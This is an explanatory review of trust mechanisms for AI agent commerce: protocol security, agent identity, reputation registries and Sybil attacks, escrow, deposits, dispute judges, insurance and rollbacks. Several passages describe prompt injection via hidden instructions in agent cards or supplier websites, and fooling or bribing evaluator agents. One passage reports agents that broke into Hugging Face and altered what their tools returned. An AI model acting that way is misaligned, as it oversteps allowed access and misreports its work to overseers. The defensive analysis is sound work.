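Lock-in matters more if the protocols that spread first are insecure, a problem that worries the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners. x402 is a good example. Its facilitator checks a payment in one step and settles it in another, which allows a high volume of payments. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) traces several kinds of flaw to this separation. A seller that delivers after the check but before settlement may never be paid, because the payment can still fail.

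Agent cards are risky because they put text written by strangers into a model's input. Ghumare describes two attacks identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, or hide instructions in a card's descriptions for the model that reads the card. Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign a card and check the signature, which exposes tampering. The signature doesn't prove that the signer is honest, so the client still has to decide whom to trust.

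Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research, protocol documents and reported incidents. They conclude that some weaknesses are manageable when people operate the system but dangerous when agents act alone. For example, a model that follows a hidden instruction can cause an unauthorised transfer. They identify 12 ways a failure in one layer can cause harm in another, but consider some speculative because few documented cases support them.

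The protocols' stewards mostly accept the problem and point to the fixes they are making. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, presents stronger security as a main feature of the July release. An agent must now check which server issued an authorisation before using it, and cannot reuse one server's credentials at another. AP2's designers treat any agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker, and require ordinary code to do every check. A shopping agent that is tricked might still buy the wrong tickets, but it should not be able to spend more than the user allowed.

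Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, wants standards for AI agents in place before losses grow. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he recalls that the American payment industry adopted chip cards only after fraud losses had passed $16 billion. His proposed standards would make it possible to prove who authorised an agent and within what limits. They would offer less protection to a buyer whose agent pays a correctly identified seller but receives nothing.

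### What companies will and won't build

Companies have built all four protocols without waiting for governments. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects this to continue for tools that help users control their agents and for protocols that help agents deal with others, because both make agents more attractive to customers. Chan puts reputation systems and commitment devices in the second group.

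Companies have less reason to build protection against failures that spread across the economy. Several businesses might use the same company's agent to manage their stock, and an attacker could hijack all of them with one hidden instruction on a supplier's website. Companies could limit the damage by pooling data on how their agents behave, or by agreeing on a way to pause agents in an emergency. But customers rarely choose an agent because it reduces risks to other people, and competitors may not want to share information, so the companies face a social dilemma of their own. In finance, American regulators standardised emergency trading halts only after the 1987 crash, and the council that monitors risks to the whole financial system was created only after the 2008 crisis.

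Chan nevertheless proposes a modest role for governments. They should monitor whether private infrastructure is secure, treats different companies' agents fairly and works with rival systems. If it falls short, they could bring companies together to write standards, regulate them or set up public institutions. Chan doubts that heavier intervention is justified yet, partly because governments may lack the skills to build such systems and users may fear surveillance. Governments are clearly needed for only one task, which is giving access to the systems that verify official IDs, so that a business's agent can prove to a supplier whom it represents.

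## Agent identity and reputation

A supplier that receives an order from an agent may want to know who is responsible for the order, how reliable the agent is, and whether it is the same agent that ordered last month. Chan and colleagues describe separate infrastructure for each need. Identity binding links an agent, or one of its actions, to a legal person such as a human or a company. Certification gives others a checkable claim about the agent, for example that a person reviews its purchases or that it deletes confidential data after use. An agent ID is a record that contains at least a unique identifier and can also include certificates and the identity of the agent's principal.

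Binding an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name, just as other drivers can't tell from a number plate who owns the car.

A certificate is useful only if its issuer checks what it certifies. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified. Many agents now have no outside certificate. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) criticizes current systems for relying on what agents' makers say about them, and proposes a registry that tests each claimed ability and stores proof of the result on a blockchain.

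### Why agents are hard to identify

Identity systems for people rely on each person having one lasting body. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that AI agents have no body and no legal standing, and often no memory of earlier sessions. Operators can also copy, modify, merge and delete agents.

Copying causes the most trouble for agent IDs. Suppose an operator runs a thousand copies of an agent with an excellent record. If all the copies share an ID, one of them can cheat and still benefit from the good record of the other 999. If each copy has its own ID, the operator can discard the one that cheated and keep using the rest. Chan and colleagues would give an ID to each instance, meaning the agent as it runs for a particular user, with its own history and tools. But an operator can copy an ID too. Otsuka and colleagues think nobody can enforce one ID per instance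 without tying the ID to particular hardware.

An agent's certificate loses most of its value if the agent is later modified, and a developer may replace the agent's model the day after it is certified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore recommends that organisations renew an agent's credentials whenever the agent or its model changes. Renewal still misses some changes in behaviour, because a hidden instruction on a web page can redirect an agent without altering its model. A model may also respond differently to the same request at different times, so even an accurate certificate cannot guarantee what the agent will do.

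An operator could merge two agents by combining their memories and tools. If one had a good record and the other a bad one, neither record would describe the merged agent, and the operator would keep the name with the better record. An operator could also delete an agent after a breach. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes the resulting gap in accountability, in which a temporary program leaves no body or legal entity to hold liable.

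Identity binding holds up better than the other two devices when a company copies or deletes its agents, because the company still exists. But it requires agents to have separate identities, and according to industry figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations provide them, while 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. The link to a principal can also get lost when agents delegate. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one service act for a user on another, handles a single step of delegation well but cannot follow a chain of sub-agents.

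### How a lasting identity supports cooperation

An agent that others can recognise has something to lose by cheating. Suppose the two agents in the data swap may meet again, and that after each round there is a probability *p* of another. Both follow a strict rule, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then to defect for ever. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that always cooperates expects

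2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2 / (1 − *p*).

An agent that defects now gets 3, and then 1 in every later round:

3 + *p* + *p*² + … = 3 + *p* / (1 − *p*).

Cooperation yields at least as many expected points as cheating if 2 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 3 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*p*, so *p* must be at least 1/2. A cheater gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so it breaks even when *p* is 1/2 and the expected number of later rounds is one. Above this threshold, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so a high chance of meeting again makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

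Agents in a large market may never meet the same partner twice, but a public record can substitute for repeated meetings. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows this with a model of online markets and forums. In each round, the model pairs players at random for a prisoner's dilemma, and then some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what the holder of each name has done. The payoffs are those of the data swap with 1 subtracted from each, which doesn't change the incentives.

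If players cannot change their names, a mild punishment is enough. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and with players in good standing, and defects against anyone who broke this rule in the previous round. A cheat gains 1 point. If it is still in the market for the next round, it must cooperate while its partner defects, which gives it 0 instead of 2 but restores its good standing. Cheating brings no net gain if 2*p* ≥ 1, so the threshold is again 1/2. Because the punishment ends after one round, this rule also works when players occasionally make mistakes.

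### Cheating under a new name

Now let the players change names for free. A cheat can defect, drop its name and return as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. It gets 3 in every round instead of 2, so no value of *p* is high enough to deter it. In general, cheating pays unless

cost of a fresh identity + value of the lost reputation > one-time gain from cheating.

The value of an agent's lost reputation is how much more the agent could expect to earn under its old name than under a new one. This loss and the price of a new name matter only to the extent that the agent is likely to stay in the market. Both are zero when names are free and newcomers are treated like everyone else.

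A community can make a reputation more valuable by treating newcomers badly. In Friedman and Resnick's version, newcomers have to cooperate while established players sometimes defect against them. A cheat that changes its name must go through this treatment again. They found similar customs online. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and people trading cards for the game *Magic* expected a newcomer to send a card first.

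Dues also apply to honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than one with dues. If a fraction *a* of the players leaves each round, the market loses *a* / (2 − *a*) of the gain from full cooperation. The loss is about 5% when a tenth of players leave each round and almost 18% when nearly a third do, which is close to the highest rate the proof covers. Dues are therefore more wasteful for agents that exist for only a few transactions, unless the record belongs to a principal who stays longer.

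One alternative is for everyone to defect once anyone has. In theory, this deters cheating without treating newcomers worse until they build a reputation, because a cheater would have no cooperative market to return to. In practice, a single typing error or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

Charging for new names raises the other cost in the condition, but a fee large enough to deter the rich shuts out the poor. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a given sum matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones, so a fee equivalent to 1 point for a wealthy player is equivalent to 100 for a poor one. Players stay for ten rounds on average, and even with full cooperation they can expect to gain at most 10 points in that time. The same problem would arise if a hobbyist's agent and a bank's agent had to pay the same fee.

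A better reputation may also increase what an agent can gain by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how a good record attracts more business, which gives an agent more to lose but also more of other people's money to steal. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 dollars a month for a 5% fee, could steal 60% of the money, and has a 90% chance each month of staying in business for another. Honest work earns it 500 dollars a month for an expected ten months, or 5,000 dollars, while theft brings in 6,000 dollars at once. The agent gains by stealing even if it can never work again, so a permanent identity would not deter it without a further penalty, such as the loss of a deposit.

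### Many names at once

When new names are easy to create, a party can escape a bad record by changing its name. It can also pose as many parties at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. For example, the owner of a bad translation agent could create fifty fake customers to praise it or to complain about its rivals. Good records then become worthless because anyone can manufacture them.

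Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a trusted authority to verify identities, it is practically impossible to stop one participant in a large network from posing as many. A computer could try to check that the other participants are distinct by asking each to solve a puzzle that takes most of a participant's processing power. But an attacker with a hundred times the power of the weakest legitimate participant can solve a hundred puzzles and pass as a hundred participants. Everyone also has to solve the puzzles at the same time, because otherwise an attacker could solve them one after another under different identities.

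Letting accepted participants vouch for new ones doesn't help. If each newcomer needs ten participants to vouch for it, an attacker who gets ten fake identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Resisting the attack without an authority therefore requires that participants have nearly equal resources and are all tested at once, which Douceur considers unrealistic. It is even less realistic for AI agents, because their owners range from people with a laptop to companies with data centres.

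### ERC-8004: an open registry in practice

ERC-8004 is a standard for identifying and rating agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, without a central authority. It defines three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. Owners can transfer these identities to each other, so a buyer can acquire a name that someone else made trustworthy.
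- The Reputation Registry stores scores and comments from an agent's clients.
- The Validation Registry stores independent checks of an agent's work, which makes it the closest of the three to certification.

None of them requires a link to a legal person. Gatta and colleagues therefore say that ERC-8004 gives an agent an identity within the protocol but not an economic identity, which would tie the agent to someone who can be made to pay.

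Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every record in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from launch to 13 May 2026. The registries launched on Ethereum on 29 January and on the other two blockchains about five days later. They held 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. The researchers found no working deployment of the third registry, the Validation Registry.

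| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

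Most registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a descriptive file, and owners had registered nearly half of all agents in batches. Xiong and colleagues describe 3 to 15% of registrations as having live services, but they counted services declared in the files, so the share that worked may be lower.

The ratings were no more reliable. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers made no x402-style payments during the period. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can get around this by opening another wallet.

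To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. Twenty reviewers with the same funder wrote about three quarters of all the ratings on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and all but one then became inactive. Shared funding does not prove a shared owner, since a company might pay the fees of many honest reviewers. The exact percentages depend on the rule used to flag reviewers, but a pattern as regular as the one on Base is hard to explain innocently.

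One rating is usually enough to fake an agent's reputation. The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, and a single score can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, yet one score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Even with scores capped at 100, one extra top score could push the typical agent rated on a 100-point scale past an average of 90.

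On Base, the attack costs about a quarter of a cent. The median agent with traceable payments there had received only 70 cents, but that is still 259 times the cost of the attack. An agent that can buy a new reputation for less than a cent has little to lose from ruining its old one, so reputation gives it little incentive to behave honestly.

The designers of ERC-8004 had warned that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybils, and expected others to build services that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet. The registries have kept growing without them. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 registrations and 505,567 feedback submissions by 1 September 2026, and concludes that the registries show only that a record exists, not whether it is meaningful.

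### Could the registry be repaired?

Xiong and colleagues propose a repair for each weakness they found.

| Weakness | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Placeholders look like working agents | Set one standard test for whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail |
| Scores use incompatible scales | Define the unit and range of each type of score, and add a standard overall rating |
| One rating can move the average | Use a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence |
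| Reviewers need not have been customers | Require proof of a payment or completed task, or at least show which ratings have it |
| Influence costs almost nothing | Make reviewers risk a stake, or give more weight to those who paid more |
| One person can use many wallets | Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and cap each group's influence |

The first three would make the records easier to read and harder for a single entry to distort. They would do little against someone with a thousand wallets, who can also shift a median. Requiring proof of payment would help more, but an owner can pay their own agent from another wallet and lose only the transaction fees. The same trick weakens a system that gives more weight to larger payments. Cheats who know that a filter looks for shared funding can also hide it by sending money through different routes.

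Xiong and colleagues have not tested the six repairs, but all of them would make cheating more expensive, which may be enough for trades worth a few cents. Only verified identity, one of the two options in the last repair, directly limits how many names a person can hold, and it requires the sort of authority that ERC-8004 was meant to avoid.

### "Know your agent" schemes

Banks must already verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies, a Chinese financial technology company, expects "know your agent" to be banks' next task. These schemes start from an accountable business or cardholder and attach the agent to it.

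Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, is one of the more developed examples. Visa approves an agent and gives it a signing key. When the agent visits a shop's website, it signs its request and states whether it wants to browse or buy. It can also indicate whether its user has an account with the shop, and supply payment details. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop then rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reported that the shop compares the result with Visa's registry of approved agents. A bot without a valid key fails the check, whatever name it uses.

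Other schemes are at an earlier stage. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced a joint "know your agent" framework on 9 September to make their protocols compatible, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026). Visa and Mastercard also released their own products for managing the risks of agents that month, according to Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026). By late November, Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and two business payment companies, BILL and Billtrust, were running pilots, according to Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026).

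Tying agents to legal persons changes both costs in the condition for honest behaviour. A business that loses the card network's approval cannot replace it for a fraction of a cent, because it has to satisfy the network again or set up another business that can. It may also lose its customers, and its victims know whom to sue. Copying agents no longer helps a cheat, because every copy can be traced to the same company.

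But fraudsters can set up shell companies or steal a signing key. Like AP2, Visa's protocol mostly reassures sellers about buyers' agents, and as with A2A agent cards, a valid signature doesn't prove honesty. The threat of a lawsuit also depends on clear law. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, although ordinary contract law may cover many simple purchases.

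There is not yet good evidence of how much cheating these schemes prevent. A November 2025 technical update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would be effective or practical at scale. ERC-8004's apparent disadvantage may also come partly from its openness, since outsiders can study a public blockchain much more easily than a card network's private records. Even so, theory gives a clear reason to expect legal identity to work better against Sybils, because it supplies the authority that Douceur found necessary.

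### Privacy, exclusion and limited disclosure

That authority can also shut people out. A card network may refuse an agent built by a small developer or a rival, and a person without official documents may be unable to verify an agent. Friedman and Resnick's entry fee instead excludes people who can't afford it.

Another drawback is the loss of anonymity. Chan and colleagues warn that identity binding could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Someone who sends an agent to ask about HIV treatment has good reason not to reveal their name to every website it visits. Agent IDs also create a security risk, because leaked records of an agent's activity could help attackers identify valuable targets and plant hidden instructions on the sites the agent uses.

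Some proposals reduce these costs by holding people accountable without requiring them to reveal who they are. In a 2008 paper, Ford and Strauss argue that bad behaviour online usually results from disposable identities rather than from anonymity. A person who can have only one pseudonym has a reputation to protect even if nobody knows their real name.

Friedman and Resnick had already shown how to issue such names with a cryptographic method called a blind signature. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

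1. A woman writes her new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. An intermediary checks that she has not asked for a pseudonym in this market before. It signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
3. She takes out the letter and shows it to others as proof that the pseudonym is the only one she has.

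The intermediary knows that a participant has a pseudonym but not which one. It might guess if a new name appeared right after it issued one, so the participant should wait before using hers. In Friedman and Resnick's model, these names make nearly full cooperation possible again. Newcomers don't have to accept worse treatment at first, and nobody is too poor to take part. If a principal's agents all had to use the same pseudonym, the method would also work when agents are copied or deleted, because the record would stay with the principal.

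Somebody still has to check that each person asks only once. Ford and Strauss suggest "pseudonym parties", events that people attend in person to receive one pseudonym each. This avoids a central database of documents but is inconvenient for people who live far away, and a company cannot attend in person. People could also sell or lend their pseudonyms, much as the owners of ERC-8004 identities can.

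Mistakes are more serious when an agent's name cannot be replaced. If an attacker hijacks the agent and uses it to cheat, its principal cannot start again under a new name. Permanent names therefore work better with short punishments, such as Friedman and Resnick's single round of defection, than with ratings that never expire.

The hardest choice is whether anyone should be able to identify the principal behind an agent that cheats. Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that knows the principal's identity and reveals it when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They leave open who could ask and on what grounds. Such an intermediary could leak or misuse what it knows. A blind signature removes that danger, but it also prevents a victim with a strong case from finding out whom to sue. For small purchases, losing a pseudonym with a good reputation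 may be enough punishment. An agent that handles large sums has more to gain from cheating once and disappearing, and its customers have a stronger claim to know that somebody can find its principal.

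## Escrow, deposits and dispute resolution

A good record deters cheating only if an agent expects enough future business to make the record worth keeping. Escrow and deposits can work even between agents that will never meet again, because they put money at risk before the trade begins. Escrow holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers, while a deposit is money the seller loses if it breaks the agreement. Both depend on a person or program to judge accurately whether the seller did what it promised.

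### One trade under three payment rules

Suppose a buyer's agent wants a translation worth 10 to its principal. A seller's agent can produce it at a cost of 6, and they agree on a price of 8. If both keep the agreement, each side gains 2.

If the buyer pays the 8 in advance, the seller ends up with 2 if it does the work and 8 if it doesn't, so a buyer that thinks ahead won't pay. If the buyer is supposed to pay on delivery, it can take a translation worth 10 and keep its 8, so a seller that thinks ahead won't spend 6 on the work. Splitting the payment doesn't help, because a seller that gets 4 in advance would have to spend 6 to earn the other 4.

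With escrow, the buyer first pays the 8 to a third party, which passes it to the seller after delivery or returns it if nothing arrives. The buyer can no longer take the translation without paying, and the seller gains 2 by working and nothing by not working.

Even with escrow, the seller can send nonsense and demand the money, or the buyer can receive a good translation and claim it is nonsense. Escrow therefore solves the problem of who goes first only if the third party can tell a translation from nonsense.

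### How large a deposit the seller needs

The judge is whoever or whatever releases the money. The price is *P*, the seller's cost is *c* and the seller's deposit is *D*. The judge catches non-delivery with probability *q* and wrongly rejects honest work with probability *r*. A seller that loses the ruling gets no payment and forfeits its deposit.

An honest seller pays the cost of the work and then wins or loses the ruling, so it expects

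(1 − *r*)*P* − *rD* − *c*.

A seller that delivers nothing saves the cost but loses more often. It expects

(1 − *q*)*P* − *qD*.

Honest work is at least as profitable as cheating if the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

(*q* − *r*)(*P* + *D*) ≥ *c*.

*P* + *D* is what the seller loses when the judge rules against it, and *q* − *r* is how much more likely that ruling becomes if the seller cheats. A judge that rejects half of good work and half of bad work has a *q* of 0.5 but does not deter cheating, because *r* is also 0.5.

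Without a deposit, escrow makes the translator honest only if *q* − *r* is at least 6/8, or 0.75. The table shows the smallest deposit that works for each of three less accurate judges.

| Chance of catching non-delivery (*q*) | Chance of rejecting honest work (*r*) | Smallest deposit | Honest seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 52 | −10 |

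In the last row, a deposit of 52 would deter cheating, but an honest seller would refuse the trade because it would face a one in five chance of losing the deposit and going unpaid, for a profit of only 2. The largest deposit an honest seller could accept with this judge is 2, which is too small to deter cheating.

In general, a suitable deposit exists only if *q*/*r* is at least *P*/(*P* − *c*). The translator's price is four times its profit, so the judge must catch non-delivery at least four times as often as it rejects honest work. If competition pushed the price down to 6.5, the ratio would have to be at least 13. Sellers with thin profit margins therefore need a more accurate judge.

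Deposits also tie up money, which favours large firms over small ones. A translator with a thousand open orders and a deposit of 7 on each has 7,000 that it cannot use. Gatta and colleagues find a similar cost in their model of reputation. A larger stake makes theft less attractive but also makes honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an agent puts in. A modest deposit may still be enough to support a good reputation. If customers always catch the theft, the agent that could earn 5,000 dollars honestly or steal 6,000 will prefer honest work once it stands to lose a deposit of a little over 1,000.

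Buyers also need a deterrent against making false complaints. If a false complaint succeeds one time in ten, it gains the buyer 0.8 on average, and a bond of 1, which the buyer loses if the complaint fails, is enough to make lying unprofitable. Giving the buyer the seller's forfeited deposit of 7 as well is fair to honest buyers, but it raises the average gain from a false complaint to 1.5, so the bond has to rise to about 1.7.

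### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic proof | Results that software can check | Cannot assess quality |
| Evaluator agent | Frequent, cheap judgements of quality | Others can trick or bribe it |
| Human arbiter | Disputes that depend on context | Slow and expensive for small trades |
| Court | Large losses | Slowest, and needs a party it can reach |

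Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, describes a payment system based on automatic proof. One agent hires another to do a computation and pays into a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that moves money when certain conditions hold. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the computation correctly, and the contract checks the proof and pays. For this kind of work *q* is close to 1 and *r* close to 0, so the agents hardly need a deposit. The system can't be used to check whether a translation reads well, because no cryptographic proof of that exists.

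Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built an automatic judge for a wider range of tasks. It works as follows:

1. The company that provides an agent writes a promise as a rule that software can check, such as "email only people on this list", and puts a deposit in a smart contract.
2. While the agent works, a program logs its actions. It regularly sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the log.
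3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to hand over the log. An independent verifier compares it with the fingerprints and applies the rule.
5. If the agent broke the promise, or the log is missing or altered, the user gets the promised payout and the bond back. Otherwise, the provider gets the bond.

The default in the user's favour matters because the provider holds the evidence against itself. An agent's own account is no safer to rely on. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues mention that METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tools returned.

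On three agent benchmarks, the system caught at least one breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Many of the missed breaches depended on details, such as a user's permission, that appeared only in conversation. When the agents' software recorded these details as structured data, the system caught a breach in 79.8% of such runs, and the false-positive rate was 7.4%. At those rates, the translator would need a deposit of about 2.5 before the change and 0.3 after it. Rates in real use would probably be worse, because a seller that wants to keep the money will look for breaches that the rules miss.

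The system also depends on the provider installing the logging program properly. And a user can trick an agent into breaking a promise and then collect the payout. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues accept this on the grounds that an agent should keep to its rules whatever the user types. But the deposit then rewards users for attacking the agent, so only providers with robust agents can afford to offer one.

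#### Evaluator agents

An evaluator agent can judge whether a translation is good enough. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, run by the blockchain platform Virtuals, in which two agents sign their terms, place the payment and the finished work in escrow, and wait for an evaluator's verdict. ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard, generalizes this design, with a client, a provider and an evaluator. The buyer and seller have to trust the evaluator instead of each other.

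Mao and colleagues list several ways in which this trust can fail. A seller can bribe the evaluator, or secretly run it. An attacker can create many evaluators so that one of them is likely to get the job, or interfere with the selection. If a seller has put down a deposit of 7 and delivered nothing, a favourable verdict is worth 15 to it, because it receives the price of 8 and keeps its deposit. A larger deposit deters cheating when the evaluator is honest, but it also increases the bribe a cheat would be willing to pay.

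Their suggested remedies include bonds that evaluators lose for misconduct, randomly chosen committees, proof that evaluators run independently, and monitoring for unusual approval patterns. A committee helps less if its members all run on the same model, because one hidden instruction in a translation could fool them all. Nobody has measured how common these attacks are. Mao and colleagues consider collusion to drain escrow one of the more speculative attacks on their list.

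#### Arbiters and the people who call them

Human judgement is too expensive to use on every trade, so several designs assume that the work is good unless somebody objects. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent puts a stake in escrow before it starts work, and the customer can challenge the result during a fixed period by posting a bond of the same size. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. Errors found after the period ends still lower the agent's reputation.

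These designs save money only if someone is willing to check claims. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) calculates when a challenge is worthwhile. Suppose both sides post a bond *b*, the winner takes the loser's bond, and checking a claim costs *k*. If the claim is false with probability *p*, a challenger expects to gain (2*p* − 1)*b* − *k*. With bonds of 8 and free checking, it should challenge any claim that is more likely false than true. If checking costs 2, it needs to be at least 62.5% sure that the claim is false. If checking costs 8, a challenge is never profitable.

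So *q* depends on the size of the trade as well as the skill of the judge, because even a panel that always rules correctly catches nobody if the trades are too small to be worth disputing.

#### Courts

Nobody can sue an agent, and Xu argues that agents therefore need smart contracts. But a victim can usually sue the agent's principal if they can find out who that is. A court can order payment out of money that nobody placed in escrow. This makes *D* larger in the honesty condition without tying up any of the seller's money, although few people would go to court over 8 dollars.

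In arbitration, the parties agree in advance to accept a private judge's decision, which courts in most countries will enforce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts between organisations that use agents should specify the arbitrators, the standards of evidence and a cancellation period for high-value commitments. It warns that these remedies work only at human speed, so an agent could make many more bad deals before anyone rules on the first.

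### Losses larger than the price

Escrow protects the buyer's payment for a service, but not money or data the buyer must hand over before the work can begin. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars for a 2-dollar fee. An escrow account can hold the fee until the exchange is complete, but the agent needs the 10 dollars first.

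The proposed Agentic Risk Standard adds an underwriter, which accepts the risk of a loss in return for a premium. In one example, the underwriter charges the user 20 cents and requires the agent to put up 1 dollar as collateral. If the agent loses the money, the user claims compensation up to an agreed limit, and the collateral covers part of that compensation. An agent that refuses to put up collateral can get the job only if a human accepts the whole risk.

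Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs, with an average failure rate of 15% and an underwriter that knew each agent's true risk. When the underwriter charged only its expected loss, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter went bankrupt. At twice that price, users bought cover for 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. Collateral also prevented roughly 12 to 23% of failures, mostly by stopping risky jobs from going ahead.

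These savings are smaller than they look because the measure of users' losses excludes the premiums they paid. Insurance mainly spreads a loss over many users, and only the collateral shifts some of it onto the agent that caused it. The simulation also relies on assumptions about how users and agents behave, so it can show trade-offs but not how much real users would save.

Its most useful result is that when the underwriter failed to recognise risky agents, cover became cheap and up to 82% of jobs had it, but the underwriter made huge losses. An underwriter whose cover is widely used may therefore be unable to pay claims. Underwriters need data on how often agents fail at particular tasks, and Hua, Peng and colleagues consider the lack of such data a bigger obstacle than the mechanics of payment.

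### Rollbacks

It is sometimes cheaper to undo an action than to compensate for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues divide agents' actions into three classes:

- Reversible actions, such as editing a file whose earlier versions are saved, need only a reliable way to restore the old version.
- Compensable actions do damage that the parties can limit and measure. If an agent deletes too much of a database, its operator can restore a backup and pay for the records and working time that the backup does not recover.
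- Excluded actions include leaking secrets and making irreversible payments. Nobody can undo these or put a reliable limit on the harm, so they need approval beforehand.

Recourse handles compensable actions. The agent's operator registers what the agent may do, how to repair any damage, what evidence counts and how much the operator will pay, and locks up a bond. After a failure, Recourse attempts the repair first and pays only for the damage that remains. Clear cases settle automatically unless someone objects, and unclear ones go to arbitration.

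In tests with simulated database faults, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by about 50% compared with a system that only checked permissions and attempted repairs. An ordinary escrow service run by one company did equally well with the same payout rules, so the advantage of Recourse's blockchain lies in who controls the money and the evidence. Much of the reduction came from allowing fewer risky actions. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of that drop, and the other 1,332 were harm that the stricter limits prevented.

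In the tests, the system also depended heavily on challengers. Losses were about five times as high when nobody challenged inflated claims, and the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims when challengers colluded. Fees can also be an obstacle. At one of the blockchain prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues consider, settling an undisputed claim would cost 278 dollars, while the largest possible payout in their database example is 1,000 dollars.

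Rollbacks also create a new way to cheat. If the buyer of the translation can reverse its payment a week later, it can keep the translation and recover the 8, with the same result as if it had refused to pay on delivery. A rollback therefore also needs a judge, unless the seller can take the goods back, as it could with a sofa but not with a data set that the buyer has already copied.

### Proving what two agents agreed

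To decide whether the translator kept its promise, a judge has to know what it promised. People usually leave a trail of emails and drafts, but two agents may agree on terms in a fraction of a second and keep different records of them.

In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, and the software company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording the terms of trades made by AI agents. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how the buyer's agent retrieves the seller's terms before paying and checks that they match a fingerprint quoted for the trade. The fingerprint goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either can recompute the fingerprint from its copy to show which terms applied, without relying on the other's records.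 The terms can also specify which country's law applies and who will settle disputes.

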